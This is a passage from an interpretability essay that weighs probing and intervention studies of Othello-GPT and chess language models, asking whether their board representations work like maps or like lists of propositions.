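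With 52 dimensions, the squares have to overlap, and the tensor product probe can no longer simply copy the linear probes' directions. Lee and colleagues still recovered those directions closely from a probe with 56 dimensions. One of their controls casts doubt on inferring from this that the network itself has a reusable part for each square. They replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones, made by giving each of the 192 combinations of square and state its own random vector and adding up the 64 that described the board. These artificial activations have no shared parts, but a tensor product probe still read them with 99% accuracy. High accuracy from a compressed probe is therefore weak evidence that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" have a common element in the network.

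### Distances between squares

The square vectors of the 52-dimensional probe are better evidence about arrangement. For each square, Lee and colleagues picked the squares with the most similar vectors, as many as it has neighbours on the board (three for a corner, five for an edge and eight elsewhere). About 60% of these were true neighbours, compared with about 11% if the vectors were unrelated to the board. Most of the others were on the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

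They also tested how well the distance between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors. They grouped all pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, and calculated the average cosine similarity in each group. The score, *R*², is the share of the variation in similarity that these averages explain. For a single row of four squares, with invented similarities, the calculation would be:

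| Pair | Columns apart | Similarity | Average for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, D4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D4, E4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| E4, F4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C4, E4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D4, F4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C4, F4 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The average of all six similarities is 0.25, and their squared differences from it add up to 0.235. The squared differences between each similarity and the average for its gap add up to 0.04. So *R*² = 1 − 0.04/0.235 ≈ 0.83, meaning the gap explains about 83% of the variation.

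The full board has 2,016 pairs and 63 possible gaps. Lee and colleagues compared Othello-GPT with two controls:

| Probe trained on | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random codes for real Othello positions | 0.24 |
| Boards with the state of each square chosen independently | 0.03 |

Chance alone would produce the lowest figure, since 63 averages fitted to 2,016 unrelated numbers would explain about 3% of their variation. The probe's design therefore does not create a board-like arrangement by itself, but the middle figure shows that it does when the positions come from real games, even if the code for each square is arbitrary.

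The directions are most similar for nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Othello discs capture one another along these lines, so the directions may reflect which squares can affect each other more than they reflect distance.

Neither measure tests every property a map might need. The gaps don't include direction, so D4 counts as equally far from C4 and E4. A procedure that moved along a row would need the step from C4 to D4 to resemble the step from D4 to E4, but vectors could score well on both measures without that property.

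The probe's scores also don't determine the angles between square vectors. In the small example, the cosine similarity of C4 and E4 is 0.6. If we multiplied the first entry of every square vector by 4 and divided the first row of *B* by 4, every score would stay the same, but the similarity would rise to 0.95. Cao and colleagues saw this in practice when the angle between two of their state vectors was 131° in one training run and 105° in another, at the same accuracy. The comparison with the controls is still informative, because similar training produced very different results on different data, but we should not rely much on the exact value of 0.54.

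### Squares whose colours vary together

The geometry might reflect only that neighbouring squares often have the same colour, an objection Li and colleagues also raised about their own plots.

Correlations could affect the result in two ways, the first of which is through the probe. A probe with too few dimensions has to let some squares overlap, and it will make fewer mistakes if the overlapping squares usually have the same state, as D4 and E4 do in the example. The random codes measure this effect, which accounts for at most 0.24 of the 0.54 if the two cases are otherwise alike. They may not be alike, because the random codes contain only the board, while Othello-GPT's activations also contain information about legal moves and recent flips. This extra information can act as noise and lead the probe to use evidence from neighbouring squares. A fairer control would add noise to the random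 codes until ordinary linear probes made as many errors on them as on the network.

Correlations could also have shaped the network itself during training. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple models that give each word a vector based only on how often words appear near each other. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the distance between the things the words stand for, the main components of the vectors vary like waves across that space. The vectors for the months, for instance, form a circle. On a board, one long wave across the columns and another down the rows would produce a grid, and shorter waves would bend it.

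The months kept their arrangement even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two of them, because many other words also vary with the season.

Vectors for chess moves can also place nearby squares close together. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) describes move vectors calculated only from which moves occur near each other in expert games. The seven moves closest to "queen to f7, check" were all queen checks on squares near f7, even though the method has no board and is not designed to predict legal moves.

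So correlations probably explain much of Othello-GPT's arrangement, but it can still be a map. Neighbouring squares vary together because of how the board is laid out, so an arrangement learned from those correlations can reflect the layout. Someone could draw a fairly good map of a country from a table of travel times, and it would still be a map if people used it to plan routes. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which a language model places numbers along a curve and uses that curve to count up and down. Still, because correlations can produce the arrangement, it could exist without any later layer using it.

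Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give evidence in *MetaOthello* that the arrangement does not depend on which token stands for which square. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but shuffled tokens, so that the token for one square in the first game stood for a different square in the second. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomised directions.

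A rotation does not change angles, so the directions must have nearly the same angles between them in both versions. This makes it unlikely that the arrangement is an accident of the random vectors each word starts training with. It does not show that the angles match the board, because two sets of mutually perpendicular directions would also line up after a rotation.

Chawla and colleagues also paired Othello with a game on the same board in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. This changes which squares vary together. After rotation, the directions for the two games still had a similarity above 0.90 in most layers. If the two games had separate networks, this would count against the objection, but a shared network may reuse one game's arrangement for the other.

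### Names, predicates and places

The tensor product probe can make the representation look like a list of propositions. Its square vectors work like names and its state vectors like predicates, so multiplying D4's vector by the one for "theirs" is similar to writing "D4 is theirs". The predicates also have a sensible structure. The three state vectors differ mainly by whether a square is empty or occupied, and secondarily by whether it is mine or theirs.

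Unlike the arbitrary names in an ordinary list, the square vectors carry information about which squares are near each other or on the same line, as the positions of marks on a map do. On Casati and Varzi's theory of maps, the representation can be both a list and a map.

The evidence is better for the arrangement than for the names. The grid also appears in the directions of ordinary linear probes, which do not assume that the network has separate parts for squares and states. The tensor product probe does assume this, but it can also read codes without such parts.

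Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours, and they leave open how the structure they found relates to the way the network works. Edits made through their probe change the predicted moves, but so do edits made with linear probes. They also note that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe.

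### Other networks and chess

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5). In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they make the stronger claim that all seven learn the layout of the board "up to isomorphism", meaning that the structure is the same even if the elements differ.

Their main test compares the networks with one another, not with the board. They gave two networks the same games, took the vectors from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear mapping that turned one set into the other. They did this both with and without using information about which vectors matched. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the networks, the games and the method.

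Two networks that both used lists could also pass this test. Even if each had its own arbitrary vector for every square and state, a linear mapping could translate one network's vectors into the other's. A network also converts its last layer directly into move scores, so networks that predict similar moves should have similar vectors there. The networks in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. For those trained on random games, the top prediction was illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate representation of the position.

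In example positions, Yuan and Søgaard took the square that a network predicted as the most likely next move and found that the square with the most similar vector was next to it on the board. This fits Lee and colleagues' results, but the examples are too few to establish how often it happens.

There appears to be no comparable study of square directions in chess networks. The nearest result is in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling a language model's output distribution to its internal state* (2026), which applied PCA to vectors describing how a chess network's choice of a move disturbs its activations. Two groups of vectors stood apart from the rest and were associated with different files (columns) of the board. These vectors are not square-state directions, so this is at most a hint that the network's activations reflect the board's layout.

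Karvonen's linear probes would supply the directions for a proper test, and chess would make it easier to separate the effect of the board's layout from that of correlation. A bishop on c4 can never reach c5, the next square up the board, because bishops stay on squares of one colour. If the arrangement of the directions came only from how each piece moves, the direction for "my bishop on c4" should be closer to those for a bishop on other squares of the same diagonals than to the one for a bishop on c5. If the directions formed a map of the board, those for c4 and c5 would be close together whichever piece stood there.

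## What editing the board shows

An arrangement of directions affects a network's predictions only if later layers use it, and neither probes nor plots can show whether they do. Interventions come closer to showing this, because they test whether the predicted moves match an edited board. In ordinary Othello, the moves almost always do. This is strong evidence that the network uses its board representation, but much weaker evidence about whether that representation is a map or a list of propositions.

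### Flipping and erasing discs

Li and colleagues tested their gradual edits on two sets of 1,000 cases. Each case consists of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. In only one set could the altered boards occur in a legal game. The network counts as predicting a move if it gives that move a probability above 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board. With ten legal moves, the ideal probability is 10% each and the cut-off is 5%. Predicting an illegal move and missing a legal one both count as errors.

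Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit. At every layer, they added the direction vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. They took the *N* squares the network ranked highest as its predictions.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual edit, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradual edit, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
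| Adding a vector to flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a vector to erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

In Nanda and colleagues' scoring, errors come in pairs because every wrong square replaces a right one. An average error of 0.10 therefore means one wrong square in about twenty boards. When Li and colleagues edited with their linear probes for black and white, the results were worse than with no edit. Those probes could hardly detect the discs' colours, so their directions were a poor guide to what the network encodes.

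The unreachable boards are a useful test because they cannot have appeared in training. Erasing a disc always produces such a board, because discs never leave an Othello board. After 20 moves there are always 24 discs, so a board with 23 is impossible at that point. A network with one unstructured code for each position in its training data would have no code for these boards. The edits therefore support the view that the representation has parts that can recur in new combinations. They don't show whether "D4 is theirs" and "E4 is theirs" share an element, because 192 unrelated directions would allow the same edits.

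Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. Where a move trapped several discs in a line, only the trapped disc next to the move mattered, as the rules imply. If C4 is mine, D4 and E4 are theirs and F4 is empty, flipping E4 makes F4 illegal along that row, but flipping D4 doesn't, because E4 is still trapped. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, presumably because good players consider more than legality.

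Edits to several squares can also be combined. Lee and colleagues added together one vector for each edited square, and the model's predictions had almost no errors. Edits made through their tensor product probe, which replace the state vector attached to a square vector, worked about as well as edits with ordinary linear directions. These results are a best case, though, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths per edited square for each test position (1,000 combinations for three squares) and used only altered boards that passed a legality check.

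### Which layers matter

Edits at a single layer often fail. When Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, the next layer restored its old colour. Repeating the edit at later layers prevented this. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe detected the new board, but the predicted moves did not change to match it. They attribute this to having too few layers left to compute the new moves. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains available, or that the network repairs its own computation after a disturbance.

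Hazineh and colleagues nevertheless got single-layer edits to work. They took a position with two legal moves, gave the network one of them, and then changed its activation vector at one layer to match the board after the other. This often meant changing several squares, since each move adds a disc and flips others. If the edit succeeds, the network's scores for the next move should resemble those it gives after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the scores showed this resemblance mainly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although linear probes still classified 99.5% of squares correctly there.

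Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found much the same in a network of the same size that they trained themselves. Their linear edit worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. They conclude that the network gathers information from earlier moves in its first layers, represents the board by the middle layers, and then computes legal moves without taking more information from earlier moves. On this account, the network has already used the board by the last layers, although it can still be read there.

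The studies disagree less than they seem to about whether editing one layer is enough. Karvonen, who compared single-layer and multi-layer edits in chess, reports that single-layer edits need to be stronger. An edit that is strong enough when repeated at eight layers may therefore be too weak at one.

### Deleting chess pieces

Karvonen tested 5,000 chess positions. In each, he edited the network's board representation to delete a piece the network was about to move. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece.

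| Network | Legal on the altered board, no edit | Legal on the altered board, with edit | Legal on the original board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The figures without an edit are low partly by design, because the unedited network often moves the piece that is supposed to be missing. An edit could therefore raise them just by making the network avoid that piece. The last column is evidence that the edit also makes the network treat the square as empty. If the edited network had only avoided the piece, nearly all its moves would have been legal on the original board too, but at least 6.6% of the larger network's moves (92.0 − 85.4) were legal only with the piece gone. In Karvonen's example, deleting the pawn on c2 allows the queen on d3 to move there.

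The edit also has side effects. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probe's heat map no longer showed it, but the other pawns were fainter. Some of the remaining illegal moves may come from using the same edit strength for every position. When he searched for a strength for each position separately, he found one that gave legal moves in about 98% of cases.

The next table gives the success rate for edits at a single layer of the 8-layer network. With no edit the rate is 41.0%.

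| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

As in Othello, edits work best in the middle of the network. Edits in the first two layers do harm, probably because the network has not yet computed a board by that point and the added vector disrupts other information. Edits at the last layer have almost no effect.

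### A contrary result in chess

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards read by their chess probes play no causal role in most of their networks' predictions. They give two main kinds of evidence.

The first kind of evidence comes from gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to an activation vector would increase an error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity calculated one gradient for the probe's error about the board and another for the network's error about the next token. They reasoned that the two should be related if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. In all 24 networks, the gradients were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034.

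For the second kind, three opponents each played White against every network and tried to provoke an illegal reply. One chose the legal moves that most increased the probability of an illegal reply, another chose the moves that made the probe's board least accurate, and the third moved at random. The table gives the share of 1,000 games in which each opponent succeeded against two of the networks.

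| How the opponent chose its moves | Network trained on 10 million random games | Network trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% |
| To mislead the probe | 54% | about 6% |
| At random | 67% | 11% |

Misleading the probe was less effective at causing illegal moves than playing at random. Of the illegal moves it did cause, only 14% in the first network and 19% in the second were legal on the board the probe read. The probe therefore matched the true position better than the network's moves did.

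But Balogh and Jelasity took their readings from the last layer. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, deleting a piece at that layer raises the success rate from 41.0% to only 42.5%, while the same deletion three layers earlier raises it to 85.5%. Someone who tested only the last layer of that network would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use its board. After the last layer, the network only converts the vector into scores, so a board still present there can no longer affect them.

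This explains the gradients fairly well, and also why training a network and a last-layer probe together did not noticeably reduce illegal moves. That training rewards the network for representing the board at a layer too late to use it. The results of the attacks are harder to dismiss. If the last layer kept an accurate copy of the board used earlier, positions that caused errors in the probe should also have caused errors in the network. But the copy may be inaccurate, because later layers may overwrite parts of it. The networks also make many illegal moves that the decoded board rules out, which suggests that they sometimes have the right position and fail to use it.

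The objection depends on results from different networks, which had fewer layers and read a different notation. Deleting pieces at each layer of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test the objection directly. If deletions in the middle layers had no effect either, their conclusion would be much stronger.

### When a board can be read but not edited

Brodjian and colleagues asked what makes a network's board representation editable. They trained identical networks on Othello and three simplified versions of it. The first version lets players place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own, the second leaves trapped discs unflipped, and the third makes both changes.

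They tried three kinds of edit, each designed to flip one disc. The linear edit makes the smallest change to the activation vector that gives a linear probe the desired output. The gradient edit follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues' edit does. The third uses an inverse map, a small network they trained to do the reverse of a probe and compute an activation vector from a board. This edit replaces the original vector at one layer with one computed from the altered board.

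To score the edits, they looked only at the squares whose legality should change. Let *d*₁ be the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the altered board, and *d*₀ its distance from the correct prediction for the original board. The edit index is

(*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *d*₁)

The index is 1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the prediction still fits the original board perfectly. An index of 0.82 means the prediction is about ten times closer to the altered board than to the original. The table also shows how well linear probes read each board, measured as the share of errors they avoid compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

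| Rules | Linear probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The version in the last row has the board that is easiest to read with a probe and hardest to edit. Every game in this version fills the squares with the same pattern of black and white, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The network never has to represent colour separately from position, and its training includes no examples of how play continues when a disc has the other colour. The probe can still predict a disc's colour, but only because the probe itself has learned the pattern.

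Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. Training pushes a network to keep only that summary. They suggest that in ordinary Othello, few simpler summaries would predict as well as the board does, so the network ends up with something close to a full board.

This doesn't explain every failure. In the version in the third row, colours do affect which moves are legal, yet no edit succeeded reliably. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map on activations from one point in the game, it did flip single discs in this version, with an index of +0.86. That map also worked at nearby points with the same player to move, but not with the other player to move. An edit can therefore fail because the researcher has the wrong tool, even if the network has a usable board.

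In ordinary Othello, the inverse map overwrites the whole vector using only the 64 square states, and the network still predicts roughly the right moves. This adds to the earlier results by showing that, at that layer, the network mostly doesn't need whatever else the vector contained about the history of the game.

### What separate edits say about form

Being able to change one square and leave the rest alone doesn't show whether the representation is a list or a map, because both allow it. A person can replace one pin on a wall map with one of a different colour without touching the other pins, just as they can change one sentence in a list. Combining several edits is no more informative, since a person can change three pins as easily as three sentences.

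The parts of a map depend on one another, but this doesn't make the blurred pawns in Karvonen's chess network evidence for a map. Moving a pin on a map changes its distance and direction from every other pin without making the other pins fainter.

Overlapping directions are a simpler explanation. Suppose the directions for "my pawn on c2" and "my pawn on d2" each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2. Subtracting twice the first direction lowers the probe's weighted sum for the second by 0.4. Karvonen subtracts a direction at five layers of the larger network, so the sum for the pawn on d2 could fall by 2 in total, whether the network represents the board as a map or as a list of propositions.

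An edit can compensate for such overlaps. Brodjian and colleagues used a linear edit that takes account of the probe's readings for all 64 squares, so it can flip D4 while holding the reading for E4 steady. This edit works well in ordinary Othello. Li and colleagues penalised changes to the other squares, but this did not clearly reduce errors. Interference between squares therefore seems to be a minor problem in Othello.

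The pattern of side effects could still be evidence about how the model arranges the squares. If deleting the pawn on c2 weakened the model's representation of the pawns on b2 and d2 more than those on g2 and h2, the overlap would follow the layout of the board. Averaging Karvonen's heat maps over many positions could show this. Correlations between squares could also produce such a pattern, just as they could explain why neighbouring squares have similar directions in Othello.

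### An experiment that separates links from coordinates

An edit can distinguish a map from a list only if the two would produce different results. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) designed such an experiment for relationships described in words. They studied 11 language models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

A model might read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and then have to say how Carol is related to Alice. It could store the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol separately, like a list of facts, and combine them when the question comes. Or it could build something more like a map, giving each person a location in a single coordinate system as it reads, so that Carol's location already reflects her relationship to Alice.

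Qin and colleagues recorded the activation vectors for this text and for "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which differs only in the first relationship. They then built a "mosaic" by combining the vectors for the first statement from one text with those for the second statement from the other.

| Activations | First statement | Second statement | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
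| First text | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | granddaughter |
| Second text | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | sister |
| Mosaic, if the model stores links | from the first text | from the second text | granddaughter |
| Mosaic, if the model stores coordinates | from the first text | from the second text | sister |

Both texts contain the same second statement, so the difference between them should not affect a model that stores links. In a model that stores coordinates, Carol's vectors should carry the location she had in the second text, where she was Alice's sister. The models mostly answered as if they stored links, across tasks about families, ages and other relationships. In the exceptions, mainly family trees, the answers moved towards those that coordinates predict and sometimes nearly matched them.

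Despite their title, Qin and colleagues found something closer to a list than to a map in the sense used for Othello. Another of their edits also suggests this. When they changed a small part of the information that the models retrieve, the models answered that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy. A list can contain both of these contradictory statements, but a family tree can't show both.

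These results do not carry over directly to Othello-GPT. The language models receive each relationship as a statement, but Othello transcripts contain no statement that D4 is next to E4. The language models also have separate activation vectors for each name, so they can attach a person to a role by adding a person vector and a role vector. Othello-GPT has to fit 64 squares into one vector. If it added 64 square vectors and 64 state vectors, the sum would show how many discs each player had but not where they were.

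### Shifting the whole board

A comparable test for Othello would use one transformation to move the contents of every square one column to the right. If C4 is mine, D4 and E4 are theirs and F4 is empty, then after the shift D4 would be mine, E4 and F4 would be theirs and G4 would be empty. The legal move at F4 should then become a legal move at G4.

The transformation could be a matrix *S* that turns the direction for "C4 is mine" into the one for "D4 is mine", and makes the same one-square shift for every state and every step along a row. With 7 steps in each of 8 rows and three states for each square, *S* has to match 168 pairs of directions. A 512-by-512 matrix can do that even if the directions are arbitrary, so fitting *S* to the whole board would not show that they are arranged like the board. Researchers would have to fit *S* to six of the rows and test it on the other two. It might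 work on those two rows if the directions were arranged like the board, but it would not if they were arbitrary.

In a further experiment based on the same principle, Qin and colleagues took the activation vectors for one name in two different roles, subtracted one from the other, and used the difference to swap the roles of two other people. The models generally answered as if those two people had each other's roles. The vector worked for names not used to calculate it, just as a shift on an Othello board would have to work for squares not used to calculate it.

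The original positions would need an empty last column, so that no disc is shifted off the board. C4 and C5 would have to be occupied, because their contents would move to D4 and D5, which are never empty in a real game. Even then, most of the shifted boards would probably be unreachable. Networks handle unreachable boards when one disc is out of place, but they might not if all the discs have moved.

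For that reason, researchers should also make the same shift square by square, with ordinary edits added together, or write the shifted board with an inverse map. Neither method requires the squares to have any particular arrangement. If both failed, the network would be unable to handle the position, and the test would provide no evidence about form. If they worked and *S* failed on the two remaining rows, that would be evidence against a regular arrangement, at least one that a single matrix can follow. As a second comparison, researchers could fit a matrix to an arbitrary reshuffling of the squares. This matrix should do worse than *S* if the layout of the board matters.

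None of the intervention studies of Othello and chess networks discussed above reports a shift like this. Hazineh and colleagues changed all the squares that differ between two moves, and Lee and colleagues changed several chosen squares, but both groups specified the new state of each square separately. The inverse map that Brodjian and colleagues trained could write an entirely new board, but they report using it to flip one or two discs.

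Even a successful shift would show only that the squares' vectors are arranged like the board. Later layers could still read the shifted squares one at a time and apply a separate rule for each legal pattern. To test whether those layers use the arrangement, researchers would need to damage it while leaving each square readable. They could remove the few dimensions in which the square directions form a grid, check that new probes can still decode the state of every square, and compare the effect with removing other dimensions that carry as much information about the discs. If the network used the grid to tell which squares lie in line, removing it should cause more mistakes about alignment, such as treating a disc on D5 as part of the row through D4.

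## How the models use the board to choose moves

Suppose again that C4 is mine, D4 and E4 are theirs and F4 is empty. A network could find that F4 is legal by checking these four squares, with a separate check for every other line on the board. Or it could have one mechanism that finds the pattern "mine, theirs, theirs, empty" wherever it occurs, using the arrangement of its square vectors. Only the second method would use the board representation as a map. Studies of single neurons in Othello-GPT mostly support the first method.

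### Neurons that work as rules

The multilayer perceptron in each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation vector and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to the activations. It can therefore work as a rule, with its weights as the conditions and the added vector as the conclusion. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives the rule for one neuron in the second layer:

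- If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then change B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule in effect assumes that the new disc on A4 has trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, but it doesn't use the state of D4. If D4 is empty, A4 must have been legal because of some other line, and the discs on B4 and C4 keep their colours. The neuron is then wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The same pattern elsewhere on the board does not activate the neuron.

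That neuron helps to build the board. Others, in later layers, help to choose moves. To find them automatically, the same study fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using 6,000 games. The trees could ask about the state of any square, the latest move and which discs it had flipped, but no more than four questions in a row. A neuron for the row from C4 to F4 would have a tree with this path:

| Question | Answer | Next step |
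|---|---|---|
| Is F4 empty? | yes | ask about E4 |
| Is E4 theirs? | yes | ask about D4 |
| Is D4 theirs? | yes | ask about C4 |
| Is C4 mine? | yes | predict high activity |

A tree can have several such paths, so one neuron may respond to any of several patterns.

In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The true share of neurons with rules may be higher, because the trees' four questions are just enough for a line with two trapped discs, and a line with three needs five. Linear formulas predicted the neurons' activity less well than the trees did, which suggests that the neurons respond to combinations of squares rather than just adding up evidence from each one. The trees did about as well when given the board that probes read from the network as when given the true board.

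Neurons specific to a single move are common enough that they could account for much of how the model identifies legal moves. For about three-quarters of the line patterns that can make a move legal, the fifth to seventh layers contain a neuron that detects the pattern almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) and responds only to patterns for that move.

### Switching the neurons off

A tree could predict a neuron's activity even if the neuron had no effect on the network's moves. In the decision-tree study, the researchers therefore replaced the output of the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

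A finer test compared two lines that can make the same move legal. For F4, one might be the row in which E4 is theirs and D4 is mine, and the other a diagonal. The researchers switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first line, then measured how much F4's probability changed in positions with only the first line and in positions with only the second. They did this for all 60 squares where a player can place a disc.

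| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares, matching line | All 60 squares, other line | 48 outer squares, matching line | 48 outer squares, other line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the lines that their rules describe. The contrast is weaker when the 12 squares next to the centre are included, and the researchers suggest that neurons share more work there. But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the matching cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise these moves.

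Both lines in this test end at F4, so the results show that the model uses partly different neurons for the row and the diagonal leading to that square. The test doesn't compare the row leading to F4 with the row leading to G4. The evidence that the model uses different neurons for those two rows comes from the rules themselves, which concern particular squares, and from the number of neurons that respond to patterns for only one move.

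### Many copies of one rule

A defender of the map view could reply that a transformer's architecture leaves little alternative to using separate neurons to detect the same pattern in different places. A convolutional network, the classic design for recognising images, applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image. A transformer applies the same weights at every move of a game, but each of its neurons receives the whole board at once, as a single vector. It therefore needs roughly one neuron for each place to detect "mine, theirs, theirs, empty" everywhere at the same time. Similarly, when engineers turn a program that loops over the squares of a board into a circuit that checks them all at once, the circuit contains many copies of the check, even though the engineers started from one general rule.

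Neither the large number of neurons nor the regularity of their rules is enough to tell whether the network learned each case separately. Othello has the same rules everywhere on the board, so any complete and correct set of checks will look like copies of one rule, even if training produced each copy independently.

How the network learns would be better evidence. Researchers could leave out of training every prediction for a position where F4 is legal only because of the row from C4 to F4. If the trained network still predicted F4 in such positions, it would have carried over what it learned from other lines, since a network that had to learn every line from examples would fail. Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed all games with one opening, but that doesn't test this because the remaining games still contain practically every line.

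Present evidence suggests that the fact that C4, D4, E4 and F4 lie in a row is stored in the weights of the neurons that check those squares. No study has shown that the network computes this fact from relations among the square vectors. A system that used a list could store premises about neighbouring squares in its weights in the same way, even though the list itself lacks them. It is not certain that the network works this way, because more than half the neurons in the sixth layer have no good description yet, and some of them might use the arrangement of the square vectors.

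### Discs that have just flipped

Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped (F1 about 97% with linear probes). To test whether this signal affects the network's moves, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the direction for "flipped" on that square. If the network relied on the signal, it should now predict the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. Measured against that altered board, the network made an average of 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

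Subtracting the "flipped" direction works, but less well than changing a disc's colour directly, which leaves about 0.10 errors. It may work partly because it also changes the disc's colour. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so a probe for "flipped" can use the disc's player-relative label as evidence. The probe's direction would then overlap with the one for the disc's owner. Researchers could check this by subtracting only the part of the "flipped" direction that is at right angles to the directions for "mine" and "theirs" on that square.

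If the signal has a role of its own, it is probably to help work out the board at later moves. A disc belongs to whoever flipped it last, or to whoever placed it if nobody has flipped it. A record of the flips at each move would therefore let later attention heads find a disc's owner without replaying the game. The decision-tree study mentions other work that found circuits of this kind, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones rather than applying rules about particular patterns. The network may thus build its board partly by a more general method than the one it uses to read it, though that method would be general across moves and need not depend on where the squares lie.

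### Moves settled before the board

If the network always computed the board first and then derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where linear probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer where applying the network's final step directly to that layer's output ranked every legal move above every illegal one.

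In the first half of a game, the network usually computes the board before the moves. From about move 30, it sometimes computes the moves first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern when they required all 64 squares to be correct, and it remained when they required only 90% of them, or only a smallest set of squares that makes each legal move playable.

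Late in a game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so the network could guess well from simpler facts, such as whether a square is empty and either surrounded by discs or on the edge. This rule of thumb would sometimes fail, which may partly explain why Cao and colleagues found illegal moves more likely near the end of a game.

Even so, the network keeps using the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs in positions after move 30, the average number of errors was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves, or that it makes a rough initial prediction in its early layers and uses the board to refine it later. Either would explain why switching off the neurons for one line often leaves the move's probability fairly high.

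### Different games that reach the same board

Two Othello games can reach the same position by different moves. A network whose predictions depend only on a board representation should make the same predictions for both from then on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

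Their first test takes two openings that lead to the same board and samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one of them. The network fails on that board if it gives any move in these continuations a probability below 1% after the other opening. The other two tests take openings that lead to different boards and use continuations that distinguish the boards. They measure precision (the share of the network's distinctions that are correct) and recall (the share of correct distinctions that the network makes).

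| Network | Same board, treated alike | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
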